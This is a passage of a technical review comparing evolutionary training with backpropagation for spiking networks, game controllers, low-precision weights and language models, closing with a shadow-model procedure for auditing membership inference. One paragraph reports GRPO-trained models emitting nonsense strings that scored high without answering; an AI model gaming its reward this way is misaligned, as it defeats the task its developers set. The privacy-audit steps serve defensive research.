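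The backward pass is more complicated when a network runs over time, because each potential depends on the one before it. Backpropagation through time treats the network as a stack of copies with the same weights, one for each time step. It works from the last copy back to the first and adds up each weight's derivatives over all the copies. It must store the state of every neuron at every step, so 1,000 neurons running for 100 steps need 100,000 stored states. Neftci and colleagues give an example in which the graphics processor's memory limited the size of spiking networks for recognizing gestures.

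A surrogate gradient differs from the true gradient of the loss, so it can point in a somewhat wrong direction. Neftci and colleagues found that researchers had succeeded with many different surrogates, and concluded that a surrogate's exact shape probably matters little for learning. It may matter more for security, since Moshruba and Parsa cite evidence that the choice of surrogate can change how much a network leaks about its training data. A comparison with evolved networks should therefore include more than one surrogate.

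Two other gradient-based methods avoid the stand-in. One adds noise to the neuron, so that its probability of firing rises smoothly with its potential. An evolution strategy smooths in a similar way, but adds the noise to the weights. *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024) explains that the average behavior of noisy neurons has exact gradients, but that ordinary backpropagation can't carry them through several layers. The other method trains an ordinary network and converts its outputs into spike rates. Eshraghian and colleagues reported that conversion gave the best accuracy on the harder datasets of still images. The missing derivative of a spike is therefore not enough reason to choose evolution.

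### EONS

EONS evolves a spiking network's structure together with its weights and needs no derivatives. Its developers designed it for neuromorphic hardware, low-power processors that run spiking networks directly. In *Evolutionary Optimization for Neuromorphic Systems*, Schuman, Mitchell and colleagues (2020) represent each network as a graph whose neurons have parameters such as a threshold and a leak, and whose connections have a weight and a delay. The delay is the number of steps a spike takes to arrive.

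EONS scores every network, picks parents by tournament selection, and builds the next generation with these operators.

| Operator | Result | Default setting |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Two children, which divide the parents' neurons and connections between them | Probability 0.5 |
| Merging | One child with all the neurons and connections of both parents | Off |
| Mutation | One child with random changes | Probability 0.9, seven changes |
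| Duplication of the best | Unchanged copies | Top 3 networks |
| Random generation | New networks without parents | 10% of the population |

By default, 54% of the random changes in EONS alter a parameter of a neuron or connection, 25% add a neuron or connection, and 21% delete one. EONS maintains diversity by adding random networks, whereas NEAT protects new structures by sorting networks into species.

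The user specifies which values the hardware allows, and EONS keeps all new networks and mutations within those limits. On the Caspian platform, for example, weights are whole numbers from −127 to 127, and delays are at most 15 steps. Another design, DANNA2, has 9-bit weights and 4-bit delays, according to *Multi-Objective Optimization for Size and Resilience of Spiking Neural Networks* (2020). EONS scores each network in the form the chip will run, so no accuracy is lost to rounding afterwards.

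Schuman and colleagues tested how tightly weights and delays can be limited, using three small data sets of iris flowers, wines and breast cancer cases. They reduced the largest allowed weight in stages from 127 to 3 and the longest allowed delay from 15 to 3, and ran EONS 100 times for each combination. Mean test accuracy stayed between roughly 90% and 92.5%, and tighter limits sometimes helped.

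With the standard limits, EONS did about as well as an ordinary network with 100 hidden units, and its results varied less from run to run. Only Whetstone, a gradient-based method for networks with all-or-nothing outputs, did better. Schuman and colleagues point out that Whetstone networks might lose some accuracy when adapted to a chip.

The evolved networks were also small. The best one for the wine data had two hidden neurons, and the best one for breast cancer had one. Subtracting 0.0000001 from the fitness for each neuron and connection made the networks much smaller, with almost no change in test accuracy. Such a small penalty only affects the choice between equally accurate networks, so many of the original connections evidently didn't improve accuracy. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where researchers developed EONS, reports that a later version of EONS produced networks that were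 as accurate as those from a backpropagation-based method but were smaller and used less energy.

These results depend on how much computation evolution uses. In *Co-Evolved Spiking Neural Network Ensembles via Marginal Contribution Fitness*, Rodriquez and Ghawaly (2026) ran EONS on the same three data sets with a population of 100 instead of 500. Mean test accuracy over 30 runs was only 82.8% on iris, 75.1% on breast cancer and 67.4% on wine. They also used different mutation settings and a different version of the chip, so the smaller population may not explain the whole drop.

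Rodriquez and Ghawaly recovered much of the accuracy by evolving teams of three networks. They scored each network by how much worse its teams did without it, which rewards networks that correct each other's mistakes. Accuracy rose to 93.1% on iris, 88.4% on breast cancer and 83.1% on wine.

One explanation for why single networks are hard to evolve is the number of possible designs. With *n* neurons there are *n*² possible connections, counting both directions and connections from a neuron to itself. If each connection is either absent or has one of 256 weights, 10 neurons allow about 2⁸⁰⁰ designs and 20 neurons allow about 2³²⁰⁰. But a large number of designs doesn't necessarily make the search hard, since the genetic algorithm that trained four million weights searched a far larger space. How often a mutation improves the network probably matters more, and changes to the wiring may improve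 it less often than small changes to weights.

Hardware can also slow evaluation. EONS has to load a new network for every candidate, and Schuman and colleagues found that this made EONS difficult to use with Intel's Loihi chip. A fast software simulator avoids the problem, and the candidates can run in parallel. An earlier version of EONS ran on nearly 300,000 processor cores.

### Controllers for games and robots

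A controller repeatedly reads the state of a game or robot and chooses an action until the episode ends. The designer can usually score the episode but can't say which action was right at each moment. The score also depends on a game or simulator that provides no derivatives, so backpropagation can't run from the score back to the weights.

Reinforcement learning avoids this problem in several ways. Policy-gradient methods choose actions partly at random, then use backpropagation to make the actions that preceded high scores more likely. An evolution strategy (ES) randomly changes the weights instead. Salimans and colleagues showed why this can help in long episodes. A simple policy-gradient method makes a new random choice at every step, so the variance of its gradient estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. ES avoids this growth by drawing its random numbers only once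 per episode. The advantage shrinks when actions have only short-lived effects, because a policy-gradient method can then ignore rewards that come much later.

In 2017, Salimans and colleagues compared evolution strategies (ES) with A3C, a leading policy-gradient method, on 51 Atari games. ES scored higher on 23 and lower on 28. Both methods used about the same amount of computation, but ES trained on 1 billion game frames and A3C on 320 million. ES took about an hour on 720 processor cores, while A3C took a day.

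Such and colleagues added a genetic algorithm and a random search that generated networks at random and kept the best. The table gives scores for five of their 13 games. DQN is a reinforcement-learning method that learns to predict how much reward each action will lead to.

| Game | DQN | A3C | ES | Genetic algorithm | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,850 | 1,197 |
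| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 4,536 | 1,164 |
| Kangaroo | 7,259 | 94 | 11,200 | 3,790 | 1,099 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 798 | 503 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 969 | 488 |

No method scored highest on all 13 games. Random search beat DQN on 3 games, ES on 3 and A3C on 6, so a high score for evolution on some of these games may only mean that good networks were easy to find. The comparison is also uneven, because DQN trained on a fifth as many frames as the evolutionary methods.

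On simulated locomotion, ES did best on the easier tasks. Salimans and colleagues measured how much simulated experience ES needed to match TRPO, another policy-gradient method, using identical networks. ES needed 0.3 times as much as TRPO on a swimming task and 0.6 times as much on a running task, but 6.9 times as much for a hopping robot and 7.9 times as much for a two-legged walker. Such and colleagues used the genetic algorithm to train a network with about 167,000 weights to make a humanoid walk. The algorithm took about 15 times as long as ES to reach a slightly worse result.

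Evolutionary training can also select networks for something other than their score. Such and colleagues built a maze in which moving straight towards the goal leads into a dead end. The genetic algorithm, ES and two reinforcement-learning methods all failed when they were rewarded for getting closer to the goal. The genetic algorithm succeeded when fitness instead measured how much a network's final position differed from those of other networks.

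The 2017 results don't show how evolution compares with newer reinforcement-learning methods such as PPO and SAC. A fair test would give each method the same amount of experience. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) does this by giving NEAT, PPO and SAC 10 million simulator steps each. NEAT could use those steps to test 100 networks in each of 100 generations, with one 1,000-step trial per network.

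Some recent work uses evolution to improve controllers already trained with gradients. *Finetuning Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Evolutionary Strategies* (2025) trained controllers with SAC for two jointed robots that have fewer motors than joints, then refined them with an evolution strategy. The performance score rose from 0.504 to 0.524 on one robot and from 0.567 to 0.596 on the other. A separate robustness score fell slightly, from 0.700 to 0.692 and from 0.800 to 0.796. These small performance gains show that evolution can add to reinforcement learning, but they don't show that it can replace it.

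Results for spiking controllers are mixed. *Spiking Neural Networks as a Controller for Emergent Swarm Agents* (2024) used EONS to design a controller that would make a swarm of simple robots circle together. Each robot had a sensor that reported only yes or no. Evolution suits this task because the reward can depend on what the whole group does. However, Rodriquez and Ghawaly found that EONS rarely produced a good single network for CartPole, a standard pole-balancing task, although teams of three networks often came close to the maximum score. Schuman and colleagues had reported unreliable results only on a harder task, landing a spacecraft. They had used four times as many evaluations and twice as many episodes per evaluation, which may explain the difference.

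### Integer and binary weights

Low-precision networks store each weight as a small whole number, or as one of only two values, to save memory and energy. Gradient descent has trouble with these weights because its steps are usually much smaller than 1. If a weight is 3 and the update is −0.004, the result rounds back to 3 and the network never changes.

The usual solution is to keep a second, precise copy of every weight during training. The network runs with the rounded weights, and the backward pass ignores the rounding and updates the precise copy. If a weight starts at 3 and each update is −0.004, the copy falls below 2.5 after 126 updates, and the rounded weight changes to 2. Ignoring the rounding is the same kind of approximation as a surrogate gradient, and Neftci and colleagues note that some methods for spiking networks came from earlier work on binary ones. A simpler option is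 to train at full precision and round at the end, but that can reduce accuracy.

A genetic algorithm can change the stored values directly, for example by adding or subtracting 1 or by flipping a binary weight. It then scores the exact network that will run, including any rounding. The EONS experiments with weights no larger than 3 show that this works on small networks.

ES is less direct because its update is an average of random perturbations, which is rarely a whole number. It therefore also needs a higher-precision copy of the weights, or a rule for turning the average into whole steps. If each candidate is rounded before scoring, the mutation size must also suit the spacing of the allowed values. With a mutation size of 0.1, a weight of exactly 2 would need a perturbation of at least five standard deviations to round to 1 or 3, so nearly all candidates would have the same value for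 that weight. With a mutation size of 0.5, about a third of them would have a different value.

Salimans and colleagues argued that gradient-free methods especially suit low-precision hardware, and Such and colleagues suggested training binary networks with genetic algorithms, but neither group tested its idea. Researchers have since evolved language models with integer weights, a problem on a very different scale. Networks whose units output only 0 or 1 lack derivatives, as spiking neurons do, and researchers also train them by changing a few weights at a time and keeping the changes that help.

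### Where backpropagation is clearly better

Image classification suits backpropagation well because the loss is smooth, every example has a correct answer, and the networks have many weights. Even on the easy MNIST digits, the evolved networks described earlier had test accuracy 0.8 points (CMA-ES) to 16.5 points (the genetic algorithm) lower than backpropagated ones.

Among spiking networks too, evolution has been used on smaller problems than gradient training. Moshruba and colleagues used surrogate gradients to train spiking image classifiers with up to about 138 million weights. They also compared evolved networks with gradient-trained ones, but the evolved networks classified only iris flowers and breast cancer cases, with 4 and 30 measurements per record. Eshraghian and colleagues recommend backpropagation where accuracy matters most, though they suggest that evolution may make better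 use of small networks.

The two methods can also be combined. *On-Sensor Data Filtering using Neuromorphic Computing for High Energy Physics Experiments* (2023) notes that EONS can start from networks that another method has trained. This could make the search much shorter, but it would make a test of whether evolution protects training data unreliable, because the first method may already have stored information about individual records in the weights.

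## Training language models without backpropagation

A language model is a network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Developers train it in two main stages. In pretraining, the weights start out random and the model learns from a huge amount of text. The text supplies the correct answer for every prediction, so the loss gives detailed feedback, and backpropagation works well. In fine-tuning, developers adapt the pretrained model to a narrower job, often with only a single score for each complete answer. Fine-tuning on scores is more like training a controller for a game, where evolution strategies (ES) can compete with backpropagation.

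The two stages also provide different evidence about security. A model fine-tuned with ES still got most of its knowledge from gradient-based pretraining. If it reveals a sentence from its training text, the leak could be evidence about ES only if the sentence came from the fine-tuning data.

### Fine-tuning with 30 candidates

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to fine-tune language models on scores of their answers. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a policy-gradient method, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm makes the tokens of answers that score above the group's average more likely. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older method, usually trains a second network to estimate the expected score.

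Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) used ES instead in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. They made 30 variants of a language model by adding random noise to every weight. Each variant answered the training questions, always picking its most likely next token. The algorithm standardized the 30 scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, then made the usual ES update. Zhang and colleagues had used 10,000 candidates for a network with 3.3 million weights, whereas this method used 30 for models with between half a billion and 14 billion weights.

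The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved, and the GRPO column gives the best of three versions. Dr.GRPO is a modified GRPO.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | PPO | GRPO | Dr.GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 27.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
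| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.9 | 13.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 42.5 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

ES did best on all seven models with the same settings, while Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement-learning methods separately for each model. But the implementation of GRPO sometimes mattered more than the choice between GRPO and ES. The smallest model solved at most 0.5% of the puzzles when trained with one implementation and 13.0% with another, so an even better implementation might have caught up with ES.

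ES showed no advantage over reinforcement learning on mathematics. Qiu and colleagues used ES to raise a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy on the MATH500 problems from 53.0% to between 76.6% and 80.6%, depending on the saved copy tested. Three published models trained with reinforcement learning scored between 78.0% and 80.6%. ES also raised accuracy on Sudoku from 2.5% to 69.5% and on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles from 0.2% to 29.5%, but those tests did not include a reinforcement-learning comparison.

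ES was more consistent than GRPO from run to run. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for giving short answers, and trained it four times with each setting. The standard deviation of the final reward was 0.004 or 0.008 with ES and between 0.038 and 0.062 with GRPO. When GRPO had little or no penalty for moving away from the original model, the trained model sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols, which earned a high reward without answering the question. Models trained with ES didn't do this, even though ES had no such penalty.

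Qiu and colleagues attribute this to smoothing. ES optimizes the average score of many nearby networks, so a trick that works for only one of them adds little to that average. They also say that a solution that scores well across nearby networks should resist adversarial attacks better, but they didn't test this. A network that tolerates noise in its weights may still be easy to fool with an altered input.

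The clearest saving is in memory, since ES stores nothing for a backward pass. Qiu and colleagues add noise to the model's weights one layer at a time, score the variant, then regenerate the same noise from its random seed and subtract it. Apart from the model itself, this needs temporary memory for only one layer. ES also avoids the computation of a backward pass, but it needs more answers. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) matched the computation of ES and GRPO by giving ES 32 perturbations and GRPO 8 answers per question.

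### How a model improves when every variant is worse

ES works with 30 candidates on a model with 7 billion weights, even though its update is almost at right angles to the true gradient. The cosine formula from the discussion of ES gives about 0.000065 for 30 random directions. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) showed that ES doesn't depend on moving the parent towards a few variants that happen to be better than it, which had been one possible explanation.

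They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 800 Sudoku or Countdown problems for 500 updates and compared the parent with its 30 variants at each update. At first, many variants beat the parent. Later, almost none did, but the parent kept improving. The same happened when they trained an image network with 60,000 weights from scratch on the MNIST digits, using 16 variants per update.

An example with invented scores shows how this is possible. Suppose the parent scores 60, and random changes to billions of weights lower each variant's score by about 10 points. The drop is similar for all of them because random perturbations in so many dimensions have nearly the same length, to within about a thousandth of one percent here. Each variant also gains or loses about 1 point, depending on whether its perturbation is partly in the direction that improves the score or partly against it. The 30 scores cluster around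 50, and the best is only about 52. Standardizing them removes the shared drop and keeps the differences, which contain the information about direction.

The update does much less damage than the perturbations. In these experiments the mutation size was 0.001 and the step size was half that, 0.0005. Averaging 30 perturbations largely cancels their random parts, so with the smaller step the parent moves about one eleventh as far as each variant did. Damage from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so it falls from 10 points to 10/120, or about 0.08. The uphill part doesn't cancel, because variants whose perturbations point partly uphill get positive weights and those that point partly downhill get negative ones. Because the step size is half the mutation size, the expected gain is half a point. The parent's expected score is about 60.4, although no variant got above about 52.

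Dailey and colleagues derived the general formula for a score with slope, curvature and noise:

expected gain ≈ *α*‖*g*‖² / √(‖*g*‖² + *σ*² tr(*Q*²)/2 + *s*²/*σ*²) − *α*² tr(*Q*)/(2*N*)

Here *α* is the step size, *σ* the mutation size, *N* the number of variants, ‖*g*‖ the length of the gradient, and *s* the size of the noise in the scores. *Q* describes the downward curvature. tr(*Q*) is the sum of the curvatures in all directions, and tr(*Q*²) is the sum of their squares.

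The number of variants appears only in the last term, the damage from random movement, so adding variants hardly helps once that term is small. In the Sudoku runs, the gain per update levelled off at about 30 variants. The random part of the update was still about 15,000 times as long as the useful part, which agrees with the cosine formula. Most of the random movement must therefore be in directions that barely affect the score.

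The formula also explains why smaller mutations don't solve the apparent problem. A language model's score is bumpy at small scales, even when the model always picks its most likely token. These bumps hide the slope when *σ* is very small, and curvature hides it when *σ* is very large. Mutation sizes of 0.0001 and 0.00025 produced some variants that scored higher than the parent, but training made less progress than at 0.001. When Dailey and colleagues updated the model using only the best of the 30 perturbations, scaled down to the usual update length, the model improved, but less than with the full average.

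Pretraining probably makes this search easier. *Neural Thickets* (2026) finds that networks specialized for various tasks lie densely around a pretrained model's weights. *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that small populations could find weight changes that improved Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. In Ba and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, larger models needed fewer variants. Cutting the population from 64 to 16 variants lowered the average reward by 0.035 for a model with 0.5 billion weights, but by only 0.003 for one with 3 billion.

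The population size needed also depends on the type of score. Cho and Han, in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, compare a right-or-wrong score with cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Training on cross-entropy can work with a population of 1, while training on a right-or-wrong score often needs about 30. With a right-or-wrong score, two variants often get the same number of answers right, and a tie doesn't show which way to change the weights.

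Mirrored pairs help when scores are smooth, but they gave Ba and colleagues no advantage on GSM8K. A small change early in a written answer can alter everything after it, so the two scores in a pair share less noise that subtracting one from the other can cancel.

### Comparisons by other groups

Researchers outside Qiu's group have reached different conclusions about which method is more accurate. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared ES with GRPO on two small models and four tasks, using 200 training examples per task. GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons, usually by no more than three or four points. On Countdown with Qwen2.5 1.5B, GRPO scored 56.4% and ES 53.0%. Qiu and colleagues had reported 37.3% for ES on the same model and task, and at most 31.0% for any reinforcement-learning method. The two groups' results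 differ from each other much more than ES and GRPO differ in either group's tests.

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* reports results closer to Qiu's. On Qwen3 4B, ES with 300 updates beat GRPO on all four tasks, including Countdown (78.6% against 74.5%) and mathematics (74.0% against 68.8%). With 100 updates, ES beat GRPO on three tasks but trailed on chemistry (68.1% against 74.9%). The ranking of the two methods can therefore depend on the length of training as well as the implementation.

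Ba and colleagues found a more consistent difference when they allowed the models several attempts. Pass@1 is the share of questions a model answers correctly in one attempt, and pass@32 is the share it answers correctly at least once in 32 attempts. Ba and colleagues trained the first three models below on GSM8K and tested them on six benchmarks. They trained the fourth on harder mathematics and tested it on four mathematical benchmarks. The table gives average percentages.

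| Model | Pass@1: untuned | Pass@1: GRPO | Pass@1: ES | Pass@32: untuned | Pass@32: GRPO | Pass@32: ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

On every model, GRPO was better with one attempt and ES was better with 32. GRPO makes successful answers more likely, which can leave little probability for correct but unusual answers. ES kept the answers more varied. However, the differences at 32 attempts are small, and ES slightly lowered single-attempt accuracy on the 7-billion-weight Qwen model. Cognizant's *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) reports the same pattern on mathematics for models with up to 32 billion weights. Qiu and several colleagues work at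 Cognizant, so Ba's results are the more independent evidence.

### Whether ES makes models forget

Fine-tuning can damage a model's existing abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on Countdown and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning. Under ES, Countdown accuracy stopped rising after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best level. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable under GRPO.

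ES changed the weights about a thousand times as much as GRPO did. It changed nearly all of them, while GRPO left about 95% almost untouched. Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to these large, widespread changes.

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* provides a strong test of whether the weights move in a random walk under ES. If they do, the formula given earlier for updates driven by pure noise should predict their distance from the starting weights. With a step size of 0.00075, 30 variants and 4 billion weights, the formula gives 86.6 after 100 updates and 173.2 after 400. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0, compared with 1.0 and 1.8 for GRPO. Nearly all the movement under ES was therefore a random walk.

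The effect on other abilities was mixed. After training on four tasks in turn, the ES model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's had risen to 78.3%. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. With 300 updates per task instead of 100, the ES model lost much of what it had learned on earlier tasks.

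Ba and colleagues dispute that moving the weights a long way causes forgetting. The weights of their ES models moved 41 to 44 times as far as those of their GRPO models, but the ES models generally kept their performance on other tasks. In the three models trained on GSM8K, average pass@32 on the other tasks rose under ES and fell under GRPO. They then reset the smaller weight changes to zero. Accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly stable until they removed a very large share of the changes, so most of the movement had little to do with what the model had learned. They suspect that Abdi's model overfitted its small training set. If so, it might also be vulnerable to membership inference, but neither group tested that.

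Cognizant's *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026) argues that the loss is often temporary. In one run, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points over the first 300 updates and later recovered. GRPO also caused severe forgetting in some settings, but less than ES on average. ES lost about 5 points on earlier tasks with 30 variants and almost none with 256. This fits the random-walk formula, under which the distance is about 2.9 times smaller with 256 variants than with 30.

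Pulling the weights slightly back towards their original values after each update had a similar effect with 30 variants, and lengthened training by only 1 to 2%. The weights still moved much further than under GRPO, so the total distance they move is a poor predictor of forgetting. Forgetting probably depends on whether the random walk enters directions that other tasks use.

### Pretraining with EGGROLL

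Pretraining is harder for ES than fine-tuning because the search starts from random weights, with no existing abilities to refine. Avoiding backpropagation also loses more information in pretraining, where each token would provide an exact derivative for every weight. Sarkar and colleagues found that pretraining needed large populations, so fine-tuning methods that use a single pair of perturbations don't carry over.

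Their method, EGGROLL, makes such populations affordable with the compact perturbations described earlier. In its general form, for a layer with *m* outputs and *n* inputs, it draws an *m* × *r* table *A* and an *n* × *r* table *B*, and uses the perturbation

*E* = *AB*ᵀ/√*r*

The rank *r* limits how varied the pattern within a single perturbation *E* can be. At rank 1, every row of *E* is a multiple of the same row. The average of *N* perturbations can have a rank as high as *Nr*, up to the smaller of *m* and *n*, so in a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, 4,096 rank-1 perturbations are enough to allow an update of any pattern. All the variants can share the multiplication by the parent's weights, and each adds only its own small correction.

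Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to pretrain a recurrent network, which reads text in order and carries an internal state from one step to the next. The network used only integer arithmetic, with 8-bit weights. The researchers increased the population from 2 to 1,048,576 while keeping 16 pieces of text in each batch. The largest populations reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, where a byte is typically one character of English text. This corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 9.5% for the correct next byte, compared with 0.4% for a uniform guess among 256 possibilities.

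The experiment shows that ES can pretrain a model for which ordinary backpropagation has no usable derivatives. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, reached a loss of 3.58 bits per byte when trained with backpropagation and ordinary 32-bit numbers. EGGROLL's lower loss doesn't show that ES is the better training method, because the two networks had different architectures and number formats. The transformer was also trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, while developers usually pretrain transformers with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

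EGGROLL was competitive with GRPO for fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Sarkar and colleagues again used recurrent language models, because the models' fixed-size internal state lets many variants run at once.

### Dust perturbs activations

In *Dust*, Dahal, Mandal and colleagues (2026) pretrained transformers without backpropagation. Instead of trying out different weights, their method adds random noise to activations, the numbers that units pass to later layers. It scores each perturbation by how much it lowers the loss, then uses the scores to average the perturbations into an estimate of the gradient.

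The idea comes from an older method called node perturbation. In the two-weight network from the introduction, the first unit multiplies an input of 2 by its weight *w* = 1 and outputs 2, and the loss is 16. Raising that output by 0.1 lowers the loss to 15.21, so the slope with respect to the output is about −0.79/0.1 = −7.9. Multiplying this by the input of 2 gives a slope with respect to *w* of about −15.8, compared with the exact value of −16 from backpropagation.

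Perturbing a layer's outputs instead of its weights makes the search much smaller. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights but only 4,096 outputs for each token. If nothing else in the network varied, 1,000 random perturbations of those outputs would give a gradient estimate with a cosine similarity of about 0.44 to the true gradient for that token. The same number of perturbations to the weights would give about 0.008. In practice, noise in one part of the network disturbs the estimates for other parts, and Dust includes measures to limit this.

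Dust also perturbs every token independently, so each token acts as a member of a "virtual" population. One run of the network tests the whole population without separate copies of the weights. Dust uses different rewards for different types of layer, because a change at one token can affect the predictions for later ones.

Dust is a zeroth-order method because it measures the loss without differentiating it. But it never builds and scores a network with altered weights, so it isn't evolutionary training in the sense used here. In weight-based ES, a training record affects the update only through each candidate's total score. Dust instead uses feedback from individual tokens, much as backpropagation does, so any privacy benefit from scoring whole networks might not carry over to it.

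Dahal and colleagues tested models with up to 243 million weights on up to 1 billion tokens of text. With large populations, Dust came close to backpropagation and did better in several settings. The largest model did better than one 120 times smaller at most population sizes, so adding weights didn't make the search less effective. As the population grew, Dust's estimated gradients matched those from backpropagation more closely.

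Dust reached a loss similar to backpropagation's in pretraining, but it needed substantially more computation. Its results don't show whether the method would work on models with many billions of weights, where large populations would require far more computation.

Dahal and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that Dust is 1,000 to 10,000 times as efficient as EGGROLL when training on a million tokens or more. They compared Dust with their own transformer version of EGGROLL, whereas Sarkar and colleagues had pretrained an integer recurrent network. The smaller search makes a large advantage plausible, but the exact factor is uncertain. The estimate is for a task with feedback on every token, and the advantage may not extend to fine-tuning on a single score per answer.

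### When to use ES

Backpropagation should be the default when every training example has a correct output and the loss has usable derivatives with respect to the weights. This includes ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning on written answers. Evolution strategies (ES) would discard most of the available feedback in these cases.

ES is worth considering when training can use a score for the final outcome, but GRPO, which uses backpropagation, can use the same score. GRPO is a sensible first choice if the model gets only one attempt at each question, while ES may be better if it can make many attempts and something can check them. The two also work in sequence. Ba and colleagues spent the first half of the updates on ES and the second half on GRPO. The model trained on harder mathematics then reached 52.3% on one attempt, nearly as good as GRPO alone, and 79.2% on 32 attempts, slightly better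 than ES alone.

ES is especially convenient when a score depends on several separate runs of the model. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked each variant a factual question and, separately, whether it knew the answer. A variant earned 2 points for a correct answer with a "yes", 1 point for any answer with a "no", and nothing for a wrong answer with a "yes". Backpropagation can't pass a derivative from one run to the other, but ES uses only the total score. Qwen2.5 3B's ability to distinguish what it knew from what it didn't rose from 0.29 to 1.02, on a measure where 0 is chance. Reinforcement learning could also reward both answers together, but it would have to divide the credit between them.

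ES has an advantage when a machine has enough memory to run a model but not to train it with backpropagation. A model with 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Gradients at the same precision take another 14, and Adam typically adds 56 for its two running averages. Backpropagation also needs memory to store each layer's outputs. LoRA is worth considering before ES. It freezes the original weights and uses backpropagation to train small additions to them, which removes most of the memory needed for gradients and Adam, but the backward pass still needs the stored outputs.

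The case for ES is strongest when part of the model has no usable derivative and a smooth substitute works badly. Sarkar's integer network is one example, and Cognizant's *What Evolution Strategies for LLM Fine-Tuning Unlocked* (2026) describes fine-tuning models directly in a low-precision format. If the model must keep its earlier abilities, developers should test those abilities throughout training and either use a larger population or pull the weights back towards their original values.

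## Testing whether a network reveals its training data

A privacy audit measures how well a membership inference attack works against a particular network. The auditor knows which records the network trained on, called members, and can therefore check every guess the attack makes. Several common mistakes in these audits would make an evolved network look safer than it is.

### The procedure

Most audits follow the method that Shokri and colleagues used on the Texas hospital records. Researchers now call the imitation models in that method shadow models.

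1. Split the data at random into the target's training records (the members), some records that the target will never see (the non-members), and a separate pool for the shadow models.
2. Train the target network on the members only.
3. Train the shadow models in the same way as the target, each on its own random sample from the pool.
4. Run each shadow model on its training records and on an equal number of records it hasn't seen. Label the outputs "in" or "out".
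5. Fit the attack, a classifier that predicts the label from the model's output and the record's true class. Shokri and colleagues fitted a separate classifier for each class.
6. Run the target on its members and non-members, apply the attack to the outputs, and compare the guesses with the truth.

The split has to be random. Otherwise, an attack can succeed by detecting some other difference between the two groups, such as the year a hospital collected the records.

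Shokri and colleagues used between 10 and 100 shadow models, depending on the data, while *ML-Leaks* (2018) describes an attack that needs only one. If there is too little data for a separate pool, the auditor can draw the shadow models' training sets from the same records as the target's. In a test on images, this overlap did not affect the attack's success.

### Shadow models for an evolved target

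If the target network was evolved, training a shadow model "in the same way" means repeating the whole evolutionary run with new data and a new random seed. Other networks from the target's final population can't serve as shadow models, because they were scored on the same records as the target.

Each shadow run should use the same algorithm, population size, mutation settings, weight limits and stopping rule as the target's training. With NEAT or EONS, each run should also evolve its own architecture, because copying the target's would skip part of the training. If the target's population started from pretrained networks, the auditor also has to repeat that pretraining on the shadow data.

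Shadow models need to be evolved with the same fitness measure as the target. Moshruba and Parsa evolved networks for accuracy on the full training set, which gives no reward for extra confidence once an answer is right. If a shadow model were instead evolved on a loss that depends on confidence, more confident correct answers would keep improving its fitness. The attack might then learn to rely on high confidence on training records, which the target may not show. If the target's candidates were scored on batches, the shadow models' candidates need batches of the same size, and they should share a batch or use separate ones as the target's candidates did.

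Records used to choose the final network can't count as non-members, because they influenced the result. This includes the records in a validation set if the developer picked the network that scored best on it.

Repeating evolution can take a long time. With 50,000 evaluations per run, as in the earlier example, evolving 256 shadow models on one processor would take about 36 hours if each evaluation lasts a hundredth of a second, and 24 years if each lasts a minute.

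### The loss-threshold attack

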